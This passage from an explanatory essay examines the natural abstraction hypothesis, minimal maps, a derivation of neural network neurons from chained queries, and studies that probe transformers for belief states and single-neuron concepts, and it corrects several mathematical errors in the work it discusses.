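The translation result assumes that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions, that they divide what they see into the same X₁ and X₂, and that both latents mediate. Wentworth and Lorell do not prove that any mind will use a natural latent. They suggest that many will, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which suits a predictor with limited bandwidth. It is also the largest redundant variable, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input.

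Testing has been slow. Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, no major experiment had appeared. Wentworth replied that the unsettled details made it hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. In *The Plan*, an update from 31 December 2025, he says that natural latents took up most of 2023 and 2024, and that he still plans to learn about abstraction by checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems.

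### Dividing the world into variables

Chan, Lang and Jenner also argued that every definition in the theory depends on which variables you use to describe the world. For example, suppose two particles on a line are either both near +1 or both near −1, with small independent errors in their positions. You can tell which side they are on from either particle, so the side is very nearly a natural latent. But you could also describe the same two particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. If the errors follow the same bell curve, these two numbers are independent, so they don't share the one bit of information that the positions shared, and there is nothing for a latent to explain.

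Wentworth replies that physics is local, which strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. On this view, relabelling the state within one place is allowed and doesn't change the information, but a variable that mixes the states of several distant places is not a fair choice. One reviewer answered that physicists use such a variable, the centre of mass, all the time, so Wentworth needs a stricter standard for a reasonable description than physicists use.

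The reply is most convincing for learners that sense the world one place at a time. Even then, locality doesn't determine how large a place should be, and the size matters. A die's bias is roughly a natural latent over 1,000 separate rolls, but Wentworth and Lorell get a poor error bound that way and expect a much better one from treating the rolls as two batches of 500. The translation theorem applies only if Alice and Bob already agree on the division, so it assumes this problem has been solved.

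Another of the reviewers' objections also applies to the minimal map. All these results identify summaries only up to a reversible recoding, and some recodings are easy to apply but practically impossible to undo, as in cryptography. So two minds could hold the same information in forms that neither could translate. Wentworth agreed entirely, and said in 2023 that the form in which minds encode abstractions had become his main subject.

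### Goals and limited memory

Relevance at a distance helps explain what makes a summary good, though this may seem to depend on what the observer wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of an arbitrary summary is the centre of the US population. The point is objective, but few people need the concept because almost nothing depends on it. People could make the concept natural by making more depend on it, for instance by passing a law that moved the capital there after every census.

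Goals affect the choice of summary more directly when memory is limited. An agent without enough memory for a lossless summary of everything that is relevant far away must decide what to leave out, and the best choice generally depends on its goals. *Natural Abstraction* studies this case by giving agents a fixed number of labels, k, in which to record the state of the world. If the agents can have any goals, no way of using the k labels is better for every agent than another way that uses all k. Any agreement on how to use the labels must therefore come from limits the environment places on which outcomes the agents can bring about.

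One of the post's examples works like a building with several prizes and two doors to each. The first door has a code with four possible values and jams 1% of the time. The second has a code with five possible values and never jams. An agent with four labels should record the first code, which gets it any prize 99% of the time, because four labels for the second code would cover only four cases in five. An agent with five labels should record only the second code. Agents with the same number of labels should therefore record the same code, whichever prize they want. But if the codes are independent, an agent with four labels and an agent with five have no information in common, even when they want the same prize.

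In another example, all agents agree on the best use of four labels. With five to 13 labels, each wants to use the extra ones for its own favourite outcome, and with 14 they agree again. The disagreement is mild because the extra labels add little to what an agent can achieve, and each agent's best summary subdivides the same four categories, much as skiers may have more words for snow than other people do but everyone can tell snow from rain. This pattern of agreement is much closer to what the natural abstraction hypothesis requires.

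It is unclear how much limits on memory constrain a mind in practice. The post cites Wentworth's example of the DNA that trees of one species share. That sequence is a good summary of what one tree reveals about another, but it is far too long for anyone to memorize. People can still refer to it and reason about it, so a mind may be able to use an abstraction that it has no room to store.

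## From minimal maps to neural networks

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each unit in a layer, called a neuron, takes a vector of incoming numbers p, multiplies them by its own weights w, adds up the results and applies a fixed function σ, so its output is σ(w·p). In *Minimal Maps, Semi-Decisions, and Neural Representations*, Past Account tries to derive this formula by answering queries with minimal maps, asking further queries about the answers, and assuming some symmetry.

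### The lemma

Past Account starts with an observation o, a hidden state h and a property U that h may have. In the street-map example, o is the photographs, h is the city, and U might be that Times Square is more than a mile from the Met. The query is whether h has U, which we have to judge from o alone.

Past Account calls this a "semi-decision", a term from the theory of computation. A semi-decision procedure stops and answers yes if the answer is yes, but may run forever if it is no. For example, you can test whether a program ever finishes by running it, but if it doesn't finish, you may never find out. The derivation doesn't depend on this. Once Past Account pairs each property with its negation, the result is an ordinary decision, because if you run a semi-decision procedure for each, one of them must stop.

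The lemma is that the probability of a yes given o keeps all the information about the answer, and that any other summary g(o) is "either equivalent in information content or lossy". The proof that the probability is lossless is essentially Wentworth's. The proof that it is minimal has a mistake. Past Account treats g as if someone computed it from the answer, which gives the inequality

I(o; answer) ≥ I(o; g(o)).

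But g is computed from the observation, so the inequality can fail. In the four-value example, the left side is about 0.36 bits. A summary that keeps everything has 2 bits of information about o, and even the minimal map has 1.5, so the inequality excludes the summary it is supposed to support.

The lemma's wording also needs correcting. The complete observation is lossless, but it isn't equivalent to the minimal map, because the label 0.9 could come from either data value, a or b. Wentworth's proof does show that every lossless summary determines the probability, and the rest of the derivation can use that instead.

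### Queries about answers

Past Account next defines a classifier as a set of properties of which exactly one holds, such as "under a mile", "one to two miles" and "over two miles". The operation "return" turns an observation o into a list with one number per property, φ(P[Uᵢ|o]), where φ is any reversible recoding. The operation "bind" applies new queries to such a list p, giving φ(P[Uⱼ|p]). Repeating "bind" builds a chain of queries in which each link receives only the previous link's answers.

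The names come from functional programming, where a structure with these two operations is called a monad if it obeys certain rules. Past Account concedes that the monad's only immediate use is to compose functions, which doesn't require a monad.

One of the rules is that "return" followed by a query must give the same result as asking the query directly. That fails here because the list may have lost information the new query needs. For example, the two readings of the data from earlier both give the list (0.5, 0.5) for q₁ and q₂. If they are equally common, the answer to "are both true?" computed from the list is always 0.25, but computed from the data it is 0.5 for one reading and 0 for the other.

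A chain of minimal maps is not necessarily a minimal map of the original observation. It is lossless for the final query only if the earlier queries preserve the information needed to answer it. Past Account doesn't explain how to choose those earlier queries, and in a real network they have to be found through training.

### The symmetry argument

To get from chained queries to σ(w·p), Past Account represents each query as a vector u in the same space as the list p. It assumes that neither rotating u and p together nor swapping them changes the answer.

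Rotation symmetry does imply that the answer depends only on u·p and the squared lengths u·u and p·p. Those three numbers fix the shape of the triangle the two vectors make, and any two triangles of the same shape and size differ only by a rotation or reflection. Past Account then argues that u·p is the only one of the three that survives swapping. But the sum u·u + p·p survives it as well. A counterexample is

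exp(−|u − p|²), where |u − p|² = u·u + p·p − 2u·p.

Rotating or swapping the vectors leaves this function unchanged. If u and p are both (1, 0), then u·p is 1 and the function equals 1. If u is (2, 0) and p is (0.5, 0), then u·p is still 1 but the function is about 0.11, so it can't depend on u·p alone. Neurons of this kind exist and are called radial units. Past Account mentions them but says they arise only if you drop the swapping assumption, which they actually satisfy.

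The argument works without the swapping assumption if the lengths of the vectors are fixed. If every u and every p has length 1, the squared lengths are constants and only u·p can vary. The counterexample then becomes exp(2u·p − 2), which is a function of u·p.

Lists of probabilities don't have a fixed length, though. The list (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.71 and (0.9, 0.1) has length 0.91. For a classifier, taking the square root of each probability makes the length 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. But σ(w·p) is calculated separately for each query, so the results in the next list need not add up to 1, and you would need to rescale the list after every layer to keep its length fixed.

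Rotation symmetry is also hard to justify when the coordinates are probabilities. A quarter turn takes (0.9, 0.1) to (−0.1, 0.9), but a probability can't be negative. Recoding the probabilities as log-odds, which can be any real number, avoids impossible values. But a rotated list contains mixtures of log-odds from different queries, and we have no general reason to treat these like the originals. Rotation symmetry makes more sense for positions in space, where the choice of axes is arbitrary. For a list of answers, the natural symmetry is that order doesn't matter, which is a much weaker condition. For example, Σ uᵢpᵢ² is unchanged if you reorder u and p in the same way, but it isn't a function of u·p.

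Suppose we grant the symmetries and fix the lengths. Each step is then σ(w·p), the weights for all the queries in a step form a matrix W, and L steps give

σ(W_L · σ(W_{L−1} · … σ(W₁ · p₀))),

which is an L-layer network. The freedom to choose φ even accounts for some variety in σ. If the probability is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), recoding it as its negative logarithm gives log(1 + e^(−x)), which is a common activation function called Softplus with the sign of its input reversed.

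For data without these symmetries, Past Account relies instead on the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function. The theorem is true but has nothing to do with minimal maps. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and this isn't evidence that they are the natural form of a query.

### What the derivation says about trained networks

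Past Account argues only that neural networks can be written as chained queries. Readers can easily take it to also support the claims that trained networks contain minimal maps and that single neurons stand for human-like concepts, but it argues for neither. The claim about chained queries is weak for the same reason as in the parked-car problem. If a neuron's output can be recoded as a number between 0 and 1, you can always invent a query with that probability.

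The claim about concepts comes from an enthusiastic comment on the post. The commenter suggested that each neuron, or small set of neurons, would contain all the information in one part of the data that is relevant to another part. This would support the idea that neurons encode human-like concepts because people and networks both learn natural abstractions. The commenter also hoped the post contained a method for extracting those abstractions from a network.

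Past Account was more cautious, answering "I'm not sure" about the recipe and admitting to not having thought about interpreting the construction "beyond the equivalence with neural networks". Past Account gave the example of designing a game character with a few knobs, whose settings determine the answers to many questions about how the character looks. Which knobs a network learns depends on how we measure success. The network is a classifier if the settings only need to determine the answers to a few queries, but it must be able to reconstruct the whole character if they need to cover every query.

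The mathematics also gives no reason to expect a minimal map to be encoded in a single neuron. The map is unique only up to a reversible recoding, so one neuron or a thousand could hold it. If the next layer had rotation symmetry, it could work equally well with a rotated list in which every coordinate mixed several queries.

### Belief states in transformers

The most direct experiments on whether trained networks contain minimal maps use transformers, the networks behind today's language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine that emits symbols as it moves between states that an observer can't see. The observer's *belief state* is the posterior distribution over those states given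 the symbols so far. It is lossless for every query about future symbols, and is the minimal map for those queries as long as no two belief states imply the same distribution over future symbols.

One of their examples is a machine that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Suppose you start watching at an unknown point. If you see 01, you know that the random digit comes next. If you see 10, you could be at either of two points in the pattern, one followed by 0 and the other by 1. The next digit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether you saw 01 or 10. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if you saw 01, and has only a 25% chance of being 0 if you saw 10. A network that kept only its prediction of the next digit would lose this distinction.

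To test whether transformers keep such distinctions, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third bit that records whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The researchers used a linear probe, which is a linear regression from the network's internal activity to the correct belief states. Distances between the states as the network represented them closely matched the true distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit). They matched the distances between next-symbol predictions poorly, with an R² of 0.31. The probe could recover the full set of belief states only from all the layers together, and not from the last layer, where only the next-symbol prediction is needed.

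Those transformers were tested on the process they had been trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six ordinary open language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. In the last 5,000 positions, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

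They also replaced the belief state inside a model with a different one at the last ten positions. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the predictions shifted to match the new belief, often about as accurately as the unaltered model matched the original. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. The model seems to use the information in the belief state, but that includes the next-letter probabilities, which might explain the shift in predictions.

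Some of the high R² is not evidence of belief tracking. Balcells and colleagues found that, for most types of process, probes also did surprisingly well when the letters were independent or each depended only on the one before. For most processes, probes still did better on the true sequences once their target took enough recent letters into account. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and similar methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

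Networks may also store beliefs in an economical form. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two simulated agents reacting to each other. If each agent has three memory states and one agent has three possible actions, a belief about the whole system takes 26 numbers to store as one joint distribution, but only 10 to store as a separate belief for each agent. Both forms contain the same information as long as the separate beliefs start out independent. Linear probes recovered the separate beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to an ideal observer's, although this did not work for every process tested. The minimal map theorem treats the two forms as interchangeable, so it doesn't explain the preference for the shorter one.

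### What networks keep beyond the task

A successful probe shows that a belief state can be recovered from a network's activity, which is evidence that the activity is close to lossless. It doesn't show that the network has discarded any information, because a network that merely copied its inputs would pass the same test if the probe were powerful enough.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, tested directly whether neural networks learn minimal maps. They trained small networks to estimate a hidden quantity from two groups of 50 noisy signals. They trained one probe to recover the posterior distribution from the network's 200 hidden neurons, and another to recover the original signals. If the neurons held a minimal map, the first probe should do well and the second badly. The first did fairly well, but the second recovered the signals about as easily as from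 a network built to copy them.

They also trained networks with memory to track a moving quantity over 40 time steps. With only 13 hidden neurons, these networks discarded some of the older measurements, but much less than an ideal tracker would. The posterior was also harder to recover from these networks than from a simple store of recent measurements. Cutting the memory to five neurons didn't produce a minimal code either.

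The poor recovery of the posterior is less damaging than it looks, because Kalburge and Lengyel trained their networks to minimise squared error. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, works out what a representation needs under several scoring rules. Squared error requires only the mean of the posterior, guessing a class requires only the most likely class, and logarithmic scoring requires the full set of probabilities. A network trained on squared error can therefore discard everything about the posterior except its mean without performing worse. But a network that keeps the input signals is not minimal under any of these rules.

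Sevetlidis also measured the excess in an image network pretrained on a large general collection of photographs. Sevetlidis trained the network further to recognise 40 biological families, then used a linear probe to try to identify which of 277 species each photograph showed.

| Further training | Width of representation | Family accuracy of probe | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 74.6% | 46.2% |
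| Families | 512 | 78.9% | 42.9% |
| Families | 64 | 82.3% | 31.5% |
| Species | 512 | 78.1% | 54.2% |

Someone who knew only the correct family could guess the species at most 14% of the time. The network trained on families did three times as well, and had lost little of the species information it started with. Narrowing the representation to 64 numbers removed more of that information, while family accuracy rose slightly. Some of what remained may be needed to predict the family, since the probabilities that a photograph belongs to each of the 40 families can hint at its species. But ordinary training seems to do little to make a network discard information it has room to keep. The theorems about agents' memories avoid this problem by assuming minimal storage.

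### Single neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers have mostly misread the neurons in language models. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Researchers had long thought that most neurons were hard to interpret because each responded to several unrelated things. They usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

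Many apparent mixtures are extensions of a single idea. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations you count and what you accept as a single idea. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

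A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), has firmer measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy comparison, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that splits into separate clusters for causation and preposition use.

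Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but the same neuron can still act on text about unrelated subjects. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both when the text is about a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron's function is clear, but "the next word is John" doesn't seem like a natural abstraction.

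A neuron with a clear meaning could still be far from a minimal map. To be one, the *Titanic* neuron would have to contain all the network's information about whether the text concerns the *Titanic*. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Either the information is divided among those neurons, so none of them is lossless, or several hold copies of it, so the network as a whole isn't minimal.

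Each prediction also involves many neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

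The neurons in these studies don't fit Past Account's formula, σ(w·p). In the Qwen and Llama models, each neuron multiplies a function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. If these neurons do turn out to match human concepts, the explanation will have to come from training and the data, because the 2020 derivation describes a different kind of neuron.
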